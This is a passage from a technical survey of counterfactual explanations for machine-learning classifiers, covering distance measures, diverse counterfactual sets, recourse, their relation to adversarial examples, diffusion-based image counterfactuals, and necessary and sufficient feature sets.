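The objective with the squared term approaches the boundary without reaching it. With summed absolute change and $\lambda = 1$, the best candidate in this example still has a logit of 0.17, so the decision has not changed. With $\lambda = 100$, the logit is about 0.002. A program therefore has to aim slightly past the boundary and check the class of the result. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) avoids this problem by making the new class a strict condition and minimising only the distance. With a linear classifier and summed absolute change, this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

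### Distance decides which features appear

Wachter and colleagues recommend summed absolute change, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between its values in the data and their median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Minimizing this distance tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate. Dividing by the MAD means that changes in features that vary a lot add less to the distance. In the linear example, the whole change now goes to the feature with the largest product $|w_k|\,\mathrm{MAD}_k$. If the second feature has more than three times the MAD of the first, the first no longer appears in the explanation.

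| Distance | Nearest boundary point | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.4, 0.8) | both features |
| Summed absolute change | (1/3, 1) | only $x_1$ |
| Summed absolute change divided by MADs of 1 and 4 | (1, −1) | only $x_2$ |

The smallest change depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For a white student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, squared Euclidean distance gave a GPA of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. GPA covers a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so even an absurd change in it counts as small. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation gave a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of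 33.1. The distance they recommend left the GPA unchanged and lowered the LSAT score to 32.4.

The data code race as 0 or 1, but the optimiser treated it as continuous and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their examples, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white and raised the LSAT score. This is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. They point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

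Scaling by the data means that two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and colleagues describe two competing lenders with different training data. A year in the job might count as the same distance as $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for the other. Neither rate reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that distance should reflect this difficulty, but they add that it varies from person to person and that a lender rarely knows it.

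### Several answers at once

Even after a distance measure is chosen, one input has many counterfactuals. In the linear example, every point just across the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is a counterfactual, and the distance only ranks them. A neural network's boundary may also have several points that are each closer to the input than any other boundary point nearby. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points and present the best result as the counterfactual. They suggest using the others as a diverse set, but their procedure doesn't ensure that the results differ.

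Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, add a reward for difference. Their method, DiCE, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

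The determinant of $K$ measures how spread out the set is. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving them further apart soon adds little to the reward.

DiCE uses a hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - z f(c_i))$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 depending on the desired class. The loss falls to zero once the logit is 1 past the boundary, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. A loss that kept falling as certainty increased would encourage larger changes than the decision requires. Continuous features use the MAD-scaled distance, and a categorical feature such as occupation adds 1 if it changes. After the search, DiCE resets continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, as long as the prediction stays in the new class.

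Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were distinct and reached the desired class, even when they asked for ten per input. When they asked for ten on the bail data, most of the counterfactuals from random restarts were duplicates or failed to reach the desired class. But DiCE's counterfactuals usually lay further from the original input. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) reports another weakness. When the input was perturbed slightly, DiCE's sets of counterfactuals changed more than those of the paper's own method on every dataset.

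What such a set looks like is clearer from an example. One network predicted an income of at most $50,000 for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma, who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE returned four people for whom the prediction was higher:

- a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- a self-employed woman of 34 with a doctorate
- a married woman of 47 who works 33 hours a week in a white-collar job
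- a married woman of 22 with a professional degree who works 57 hours a week

All four counterfactuals describe the model correctly, and someone auditing it would want to know about the role of marriage and sex, but they are nearly useless as career advice. Mothilal and colleagues found that over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. They filter out such cases after the search. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) enforces constraints on the data during the search and reports pairwise diversity comparable to DiCE's on most datasets. The gap was largest on a dataset where the constraints allowed few changes.

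### Replacing parts of an image

Images need a different kind of search, because the nearest image that a network classifies differently usually looks identical to the original. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu et al., 2019) allows only changes that copy material from a real image of the other class, called the "distractor image" in the paper and the "donor image" here. Given a query image $I$ of class $P$ and a donor $I'$ of class $Q$, the aim is to replace the contents of as few regions of $I$ as possible with contents from $I'$ so that the network classifies the result as $Q$.

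The copying takes place in the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which together form a grid of cells, $F(I)$, with a list of numbers in each cell. The edited grid is

$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F(I) + a \circ P_\pi F(I')$$

where $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P_\pi$ rearranges the donor's cells, so that a beak on the left of one picture can replace a beak on the right of the other. The aim is to use as few ones in $a$ as possible.

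Trying every combination of edits would take too long, so Goyal and colleagues make one edit at a time. Their bird classifier has a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. The exhaustive search tries each swap, keeps the one that raises the probability of $Q$ most, and repeats with the remaining cells until the decision changes. A faster version replaces the zeros and ones in $a$ and $P_\pi$ with fractions that sum to 1 and adjusts them by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them back towards zero or one. On the bird photographs, this version found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 80% of cases.

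Changing the decision took 2.67 edits on average for handwritten digits. For birds, it took 7.4 edits when the other species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar species. The method chose the same cell to edit first in 78% of comparisons between donors of the same species, but in only 42% of comparisons between donors of different species. This is a good sign, since the explanation should depend more on the foil than on the photograph that represents it.

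It is less clear that the edits swap matching parts. The edited regions were near a recognisable part of the bird, such as the crown or a wing, in 75% of cases in the query and 80% in the donor, but near the same part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one example, the edit replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues take the 20% as a sign that the network has learned the parts of a bird, but most edits do not support an explanation like "if this beak had looked like that beak". Because the network classifies a mixture of internal features, there may also be no real photograph that would produce the edited grid. The paper's composite pictures, which paste one region over another, are only illustrations.

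Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, adapt the approach to images that the network gets wrong, with the correct class as the foil. Instead of one donor, their method draws on 20 correctly classified images. It works as follows:

1. Dim the feature grid around each cell in turn and record how far the prediction falls.
2. Select the cell whose dimming matters most.
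3. Replace it with a cell from the other images that resembles it and also raises the probability of the correct class. Only the most influential cells of each image are candidates.
4. Repeat until the network gives the correct class, or give up after 100 rounds.

Requiring resemblance should discourage swaps such as legs for a head. Step 2 chooses the cell crudely. Zhang and colleagues call the scores approximate Shapley values, but they remove each cell only from the complete grid instead of averaging over all orders of removal. If either of two cells alone is enough for the wrong class, dimming one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

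The output is two heatmaps. For a cactus wren that the network misclassified as a roadrunner, the first map marks the head, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the source of the mistake, and the second marks the feet, which they say determine the correct class. They call the regions in the first map "invariant", but their formula gives zero wherever the edits left the features unchanged, so the map shows what the edits removed.

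The new method took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for Goyal and colleagues' method. In the kind of pixel test described in the previous section, it outscored CCE's saliency maps by 43.02 to 40.47 on one network's bird images. That test evaluates heatmaps in general, so the result doesn't show that the replaced parts are the ones a bird expert would use to distinguish two species.

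### The routes that one counterfactual hides

An applicant who receives a single counterfactual may conclude that no other change would have altered the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. Suppose the model would also have accepted him if he were white, but the distance measure counts that as a larger change. Kenji would then receive a true explanation about his experience without learning that he has grounds for a complaint. A company that can choose among true counterfactuals has an incentive to give him the one about experience.

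The usual reply is to show a diverse set of counterfactuals. This helps someone planning her next application, who needs to know which features she can change, but it may do little for someone who suspects discrimination, which usually concerns features she can't change. Software that holds race and age fixed to make counterfactuals more practical therefore removes the ones that could expose discrimination. Checking each suspect feature separately can also miss it. A model might reject a woman who is not white, reject her again if only her race or only her sex is changed, and accept her if both are changed. The number of combinations to check roughly doubles with each additional feature.

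Companies also have a reason to withhold counterfactuals, because they can reveal the model. In the two-feature linear model, (0.4, 0.8) and (1/3, 1) together determine the whole boundary. Larger models take many more points, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals will eventually reveal any model. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing. This seems better for contesting a decision, since the company no longer chooses which counterfactuals people see, although Kenji would still have to suspect the right feature.

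### When the change has to happen in the world

A counterfactual changes some of the model's inputs and holds the rest fixed, which people often can't do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, and together these are enough. The $25,000 rise in the salary counterfactual is two and a half times what she needs.

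A counterfactual can also understate the changes needed. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant takes a better-paid job because the explanation mentioned income, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment, it may reject her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to produce the counterfactual input only if the changed features don't affect other features.

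Their remedy is to search over actions instead of inputs. The program works out how each action would affect the other features, then picks the easiest action that leads to approval. This requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, which is often much harder to obtain than the classifier. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out for that reason. They also note that treating features separately is sensible when people are checking their records for mistakes. If the lender has typed in the wrong salary, correcting it doesn't change the bank balance.

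Even a change that works today may stop working if many people make it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers a company whose model screens programmers partly by their GitHub activity. Rejected applicants who learn this can install a tool that generates activity automatically. If many do, activity stops indicating skill, and the next version of the model ignores it. In a simulation based on college admissions data, König and colleagues retrained the model after applicants had followed their recommendations. The acceptance rate of those who had followed counterfactual explanations fell by nearly 80%.

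That figure comes from a harsh test, because the researchers deliberately made the uninformative kind of change easier to make. Recommending only changes to the causes of the real outcome, such as learning to program, kept acceptance rates the same in all their experiments. This does not always work, however. They also construct a case in which advice to get a degree fails after retraining, because the degree no longer distinguishes stronger applicants from weaker ones.

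Wachter and colleagues have proposed a legal answer, which Barocas and colleagues discuss: the lender should treat a counterfactual as a promise and approve anyone who makes the change, even if the model has since changed. This would protect an applicant who spent two years earning a degree on the company's advice, but also one who spent an afternoon installing a tool to inflate her GitHub activity. A company bound by such promises would therefore have good reason to check what its counterfactuals recommend.

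## Telling a counterfactual from an adversarial example

For a photograph, the search for the nearest counterfactual usually returns an image that looks just like the original. Security researchers call such an image an adversarial example, meaning an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. They were producing these by 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed much the same optimisation as a way to explain decisions.

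This can happen in a linear model because tiny changes to many features can add up to a different decision. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the classifier gives every pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the logit is 2. The squared length of the weight vector is 1, so the shortest route to the boundary changes each pixel by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, which nobody would notice. In the two-feature model of the previous section, where the logit was also 2, the same formula gave changes of 0.6 and 0.2.

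Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". If they are right, something other than the mathematics must explain why people find counterfactuals informative but adversarial examples baffling.

### The true label

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they are different things that the same method happens to find. Write $h(x)$ for the class the model assigns to $x$. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different class, as before. An adversarial example $a$ only has to lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, but its new class must be wrong:

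$$d(a, x) < \varepsilon, \qquad h(a) \neq h(x), \qquad h(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a)$$

To show that the definitions differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. One could still take a handwritten 3 and find the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9, which would be a counterfactual. But there would be no adversarial examples, because the classifier would never misclassify an input.

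A counterfactual should stay close to the original input so that it leaves out irrelevant changes. Suppose a lender's model ignores gender, and two altered applications make the same changes and both succeed, but one also changes the applicant's gender. The closer one leaves gender alone. An applicant who saw only the other would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. An attacker has no reason to avoid irrelevant changes, and may even prefer a more distant example, since those tend to fool other models as well.

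Freiesleben also explains why the search finds mostly errors on image data and fewer on tabular data. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The network is therefore likely to be unreliable on a nearby input that it labels differently.

The definitions are clear but overlap. If the model misclassifies the nearest input that it assigns to a different class, that input is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, and the definitions don't settle whether it explains anything. A wrong label can make a counterfactual more informative. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The false form is an adversarial example, but an auditor would learn more about the lender's model from "you would have been approved with two more pets" than from any statement about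 salary.

The true label may also be unknown, as Freiesleben acknowledges. He suggests defining a misclassification as a change of decision that results from altering causally irrelevant features. This definition would cover the pets, but it requires a causal model, and he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

### Whether the change means anything

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and look for the difference in what the features mean to people. Income and grade-point average mean something to the person receiving an explanation. Because the redness of one pixel doesn't, nobody learns anything from hearing that a slightly redder pixel would have changed the label from "building" to "car".

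They reject two other explanations, both from Wachter and colleagues. The first is that attacks use the wrong distance and spread the change over too many features, but Su and colleagues changed only a single pixel and could still, in most cases, make a network misclassify the image. The second is that adversarial images could not be images of the real world, but other researchers printed such images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier.

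Browne and Swift want counterfactuals stated in terms of a network's internal features, such as "with more activity in the neuron for hubcaps, the network would have classified this building as a car". This works only if the neurons have meanings that people can name, but Browne and Swift cite one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben objects that meaningful features do not prevent attacks, as the pets example shows. He also notes that Goyal and colleagues produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for photographs without naming any internal features. Both objections are much weaker if the condition applies to the change as a whole. A change to a thousand pixels can mean "smile" even though no single pixel does. The change in the number of pets is also meaningful, which is why it works well as both an explanation and an attack.

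Browne and Swift also raise a difficulty for any definition that depends on the true label. A prediction that a picture shows a tennis ball can be right or wrong, but a decision to refuse a loan itself makes it true that the loan is refused. A lender does learn whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### When both methods return the same point

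Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare what the algorithms actually return. One comparison sets the method of Wachter and colleagues against DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest boundary until the class changes. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, DeepFool takes the shortest route to the boundary, with the formula from the previous section. With squared Euclidean distance and a target score of 0, the counterfactual search changes the input by

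$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight on the distance. DeepFool's formula is the same without $\lambda$, so the two changes coincide as $\lambda$ approaches zero. (The paper gives a different value of $\lambda$ for this, because its derivation drops a factor of $1/\lambda$.) In the two-feature example with $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual search stops at (0.45, 0.82) and DeepFool at (0.4, 0.8).

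Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two results. None of their experiments violated it, but it can be very loose. In this example, it is 5.7, while the actual distance is 0.06. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit while the actual distance shrinks to zero.

The experiments are more informative. For neural networks trained on bail and income data, the researchers ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The counterfactual method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 with those of two gradient-based attacks. However, every method could change every feature and used Euclidean distance instead of the scaled absolute distance that Wachter and colleagues had chosen to keep explanations short, so some of the agreement comes from the set-up.

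A second result matters more for images. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method with an adversarial attack, both of which search only among realistic inputs. They prove that the two have the same objective if they use the same model of what is realistic and can change every feature. In their comparison, the correlations were 0.98 and 1.00. Requiring realistic inputs, the usual remedy for adversarial counterfactuals, is therefore not enough on its own to distinguish an explanation from an attack.

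### Searching inside a generator

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the remedy as an extra condition on the search:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{with } f(\tilde x) < 0 \text{ and } \tilde x \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $f$ is positive for the original class, and $\mathcal{M}$, the data manifold, is the set of images that could plausibly have come from the data. Nobody can write this set down, so researchers use a generative model in its place, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset, often from a short list of numbers called a code.

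Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use the idea in its simplest form. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, runs an encoder $E$ to turn the image into a code $z = E(x)$. It then changes the code in small steps that raise the classifier's output for the target class, where $G$ is the generator and $\eta$ the step size:

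$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

The search stops when the output reaches the target. It has no penalty for distance, so the result stays near the original only because the search starts there.

For handwritten digits, the code has 64 numbers instead of 784 pixels. In one example, a network misread a 6 as a 0 and gave the correct class a probability of 0.15. Over 1,000 search steps, the upper left stroke grew longer and the probability rose to 0.70. But encoding and decoding the image had already raised the probability to 0.27 before the search began, so more than a fifth of the improvement came from the generator's imperfect copy of the digit.

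Goldwasser and Hooker also turn counterfactuals into attribution scores. They train a predictor for each labelled attribute, such as glasses or lipstick, and score the attribute by how much its prediction differs between the original and the counterfactual. The scores are a convenient summary of many edits, but they describe only the edits themselves. If a counterfactual adds both glasses and lipstick, the scores do not show which one changed the decision.

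### Noise, guidance and masks

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise from images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie were the first to use one for counterfactuals, in a 2022 method called DiME. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, present a faster version, which works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original image $x$. With $\epsilon$ for random noise, the result is $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The diffusion model has 200 noise levels and MaskDiME starts from level 60, which leaves much of the image intact.
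2. Give the classifier a clean version of the image, which at first is the original. Compute a loss $L$ that is low when the classifier assigns the target class and the image still resembles the original.
3. Remove a little noise, and shift the result in the direction that lowers the loss. The new image comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu - \Sigma\,\nabla L$ and variance $\Sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the diffusion model's own predictions.
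4. Keep the new content only at the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, 5% of them for smiles and 10% for most other tasks. Everywhere else, restore the original with the matching amount of noise.
5. Estimate a new clean version in a single calculation, apply a smaller mask to it, and go back to step 2 until no noise is left.

The classifier needs a clean version because it was trained on clean images. DiME obtained one by running the rest of the denoising process at every step. From level 60, that takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps for one counterfactual. MaskDiME obtains the clean version with a single calculation instead, which makes it over 30 times faster than DiME.

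ACE, published in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack. It passes the attack's gradient through a diffusion model, which filters out much of the imperceptible noise the attack would otherwise add. ACE then restores the original pixels outside the regions that changed most.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level throughout. It mixes the image with noise in proportions of 60 to 40 and edits this mixture up to 15 times. After each edit, a second network predicts the clean image, and editing stops once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Once the mask includes a region, that region stays editable, so that later steps don't undo a half-formed change, such as a smile. FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

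### What the scores measure

Researchers usually compare these methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling. The scores below are for changing a classifier's decision about whether the person is smiling. The ACE scores are for the version that penalises the summed absolute change.

| Method | Decisions changed | FID (lower is better) | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Shift in output |
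|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

The flip rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier's decision changes. It does not depend on how the change came about, so a successful attack scores 100%.

Two metrics measure how close a counterfactual is to the original image: face similarity and the number of changed attributes. Both are computed with other networks, which recognise faces and attributes. Scores on both are better for smaller changes, so a change that is only imperceptible noise can score well.

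The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of the edited images with those of real ones, as computed by another network. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can be biased when large parts of an image stay the same. A common correction edits half of the dataset and compares the result with the other half, which raises MaskDiME's score from 0.71 to 3.29 (lower is better). Even the corrected score would probably be good for images with a little invisible noise, so an ordinary adversarial example could do well on every measure so far.

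The last column measures how strongly the edit shifts the classifier's output towards the target class. A larger shift conflicts with the aim of keeping the edit small. When Zeng and colleagues let FiRe continue past its stopping point, on a higher-resolution set of faces, the shift rose from 0.62 to 0.66 but the FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47. FiRe's low score in the table therefore reflects a choice about when to stop. Diversity is also hard to interpret. DiME's repeated runs differ about five times as much as MaskDiME's, but Guo and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant changes in the background.

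Smiles are also an easy test. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougar and cheetah, DiME changed no decisions. The same version of ACE changed between 47% and 85% of them, and MaskDiME changed at least 99.7%. FiRe has no ImageNet results, but on chest X-rays it changed every decision about whether the patient had a pacemaker. Its FID there was also better than MaskDiME's (17.4 against 22.0).

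### Realistic edits can still be adversarial

Bender and colleagues argue that a generator solves only part of the problem, because a network can have weak spots even among realistic images. They adapt three requirements that Swartout and Moore set in 1993 for the explanations of expert systems. Fidelity means the edit reflects how the classifier behaves in general and does not exploit a local quirk. Understandability means the edit changes only a few recognisable things, so they prefer one clear change to the mouth over a faint mixture of unrelated changes, even if the mixture is a smaller edit. Sufficiency means the explanation gives people enough to act on, which in practice requires several different counterfactuals for the same image.

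Their test of fidelity is the most direct check for adversarial examples in this literature. They train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the successful counterfactuals also change the second network's decision. An edit that works only because of a quirk in the first network's weights should not change the second network's decision.

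| Task | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 91% | 98% | 78% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 64% | 80% | 52% | 98% |
| Smiling, with a tag in the corner | 12% | 56% | 15% | 100% |
| Malignant tissue | 45% | 29% | 60% | 100% |

FastDiME is an earlier attempt to speed up DiME, and SCE, the smooth counterfactual explorer, is Bender and colleagues' own method. For the third task, they added a copyright-style tag to the photographs that correlated with smiling, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. DiME changed 88.5% of the decisions on these images, but only 12% of those changes carried over to the second network. Most of its edits were therefore adversarial by this test, even though they came from a generator.

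SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which has fewer local quirks to exploit. At every step it undoes unneeded changes, and it blocks changes that earlier counterfactuals for the same image used. On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, removing the generator reduced the share of counterfactuals that carried over, from 96% to 41%.

The test favours SCE, however, since SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. Freiesleben warns that an imitation may misrepresent the original model. SCE reduces this risk by checking each result on the original classifier. But if a counterfactual correctly reveals a peculiarity of the original that the test's imitation lacks, the test wrongly counts it as a failure.

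A second experiment is more convincing because it measures whether the counterfactuals are useful. A simulated user who knows the correct answers looks at the counterfactuals and corrects the training data, and the researchers retrain the classifier. On the photographs with tags, this procedure eliminated 70% of the errors with SCE's counterfactuals, compared with 38% for ACE, 8% for FastDiME and 3% for DiME. Real users do not know all the correct answers, so they would probably gain less.

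### What the generator adds and hides

A realistic edit may show what the generator can easily draw rather than what the classifier uses. Suppose that in some set of photographs, the width of a smile, $s$, and the brightness of the teeth, $t$, are always equal. One classifier uses only $s$ and another uses only $t$, and each changes its decision when its feature crosses 0.5. For an image with $s = t = 1$, the nearest realistic counterfactual is $s = t = 0.5$ in both cases, so the explanations are identical even though the classifiers use different features. An unrestricted search would reveal the difference by returning $(s, t) = (0.5, 1)$ for the first classifier and $(1, 0.5)$ for the second.

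Experiments with a method called C-VCE show that a generator can obscure what a real classifier responds to. The method, described in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026), builds a predictor of named attributes into the diffusion model. To get a counterfactual, the user switches an attribute such as "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model redraws the image to match. The gradient of an external classifier selects the region to redraw, but what appears there depends on what the generator has learned about smiles. On CelebA, C-VCE changed 97.9% of the decisions about smiling. An earlier diffusion method, L-DVCE, changed 99.8%, but C-VCE's edits altered the pixels 31% less on average.

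The researchers then used both methods to try to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the classifier's decision in 75% of cases, with visible and rather crude facial hair. C-VCE did so in 1% of cases, because its generator suppressed the edit. L-DVCE's results indicate that the classifier does respond to a beard on a woman's face, which someone who used only C-VCE would not discover. The suppression is therefore misleading as an explanation of the classifier, although Oueslati and colleagues present it as respect for the data.

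Generators also remove the imperceptible changes that make adversarial examples work. Researchers disagree about why those changes cause misclassification, but one theory Freiesleben describes is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. If so, an adversarial example contains a pattern the classifier uses but people can't interpret, and a realistic counterfactual leaves that pattern out. A company that needs to know how its classifier could fail should examine both.

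SCE's success with the tagged photographs shows that a generator doesn't always hide a classifier's flaws. Whether it does probably depends on whether it can change the suspicious feature separately. In Bender and colleagues' tissue images, every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign sample from another. SCE's counterfactuals eliminated only 22% of the errors there, its lowest result. This fits the example of the smile and the teeth, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

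Two checks would help. One is to run the classifier on the generator's unedited copy of the image, as Goldwasser and Hooker did with the misread 6, to see how much of the change comes from copying alone. The other is to put parts of the generated image into the original and see which ones matter to the classifier. CLEAR Image, covered in the next section, takes a related approach.

Text classifiers raise the same problem, but a program can't make a word slightly different, because a small step in the word's embedding usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. Instead, a language model can fill in blanked-out words or rewrite the sentence, and the program keeps the version with the fewest changes among those the classifier labels differently. In a film review, for example, the model might replace "superb" with "wooden". People can read these edits, but an edit can still expose an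 error, for instance if replacing "film" with "movie" turns a positive review into a negative one. The language model can also hide errors, because it tends to make natural changes. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied relied on the word "Posting" in the message header. A language model that had to turn a post about atheism into one about Christianity would probably rewrite the argument and leave the header unchanged.

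## Necessary and sufficient features: what must be present and what must be absent

A counterfactual shows one change that would have altered a decision, but not which other changes would have altered it or which parts of the input were enough to produce it. In logic, features that are enough to produce a class are sufficient for it, and features that the class requires are necessary for it. An attribution score merges sufficiency and necessity into one number.

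### Two families of sets

Take a classifier with three features, each either 0 or 1, that outputs class 1 when

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

and class 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.6, so the output is 1.

A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values keeps the class the same, whatever values the other features take. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both sufficient because the features in each contribute 0.5 on their own. Neither set stays sufficient if a feature is removed, since feature 1 alone contributes only 0.4 and features 2 and 3 together only 0.2, so these are the minimal sufficient sets.

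Necessity concerns what happens to the decision when some features change and the rest stay fixed. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and alters the decision. Setting only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ to 0 leaves 0.5, which is still enough, but setting both to 0 leaves 0.4, which is not. The minimal sets of features whose change alters the decision are therefore {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is necessary by itself, but the decision needs only one of features 2 and 3.

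Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, define both kinds of set for any classifier $h$ and input $x$. A set $S$ is sufficient, and a set $C$ can alter the decision, if respectively

$$\text{for every } z \text{ with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S:\quad h(z) = h(x)$$

$$\text{for some } z \text{ with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \notin C:\quad h(z) \neq h(x)$$

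They call a minimal $C$ a contrastive explanation, but it contrasts the class with any other class, not with a chosen foil, so "contrastive set" is a less misleading name.

A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set, which makes it a hitting set of the contrastive sets. If $S$ is not sufficient, some change to the features outside it alters the class, so a contrastive set lies entirely outside $S$. Conversely, if a contrastive set lies entirely outside $S$, some change to it alters the class while $S$ stays fixed, so $S$ is not sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. In the example, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1,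 3}.

Now compare the Shapley values, with all zeros as the baseline. Feature 1 switches the output to 1 whenever it arrives second or third, in four of the six possible orders. Features 2 and 3 each do so in one order. The scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a reasonable ranking. But suppose the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2:

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets | Shapley values |
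|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 0.2 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The two families swap places and the scores stay exactly the same. With the higher threshold, feature 1 is necessary but not sufficient. With the lower one, it is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two models produced them. (There are also graded measures of necessity and sufficiency, which the next section covers.)

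### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

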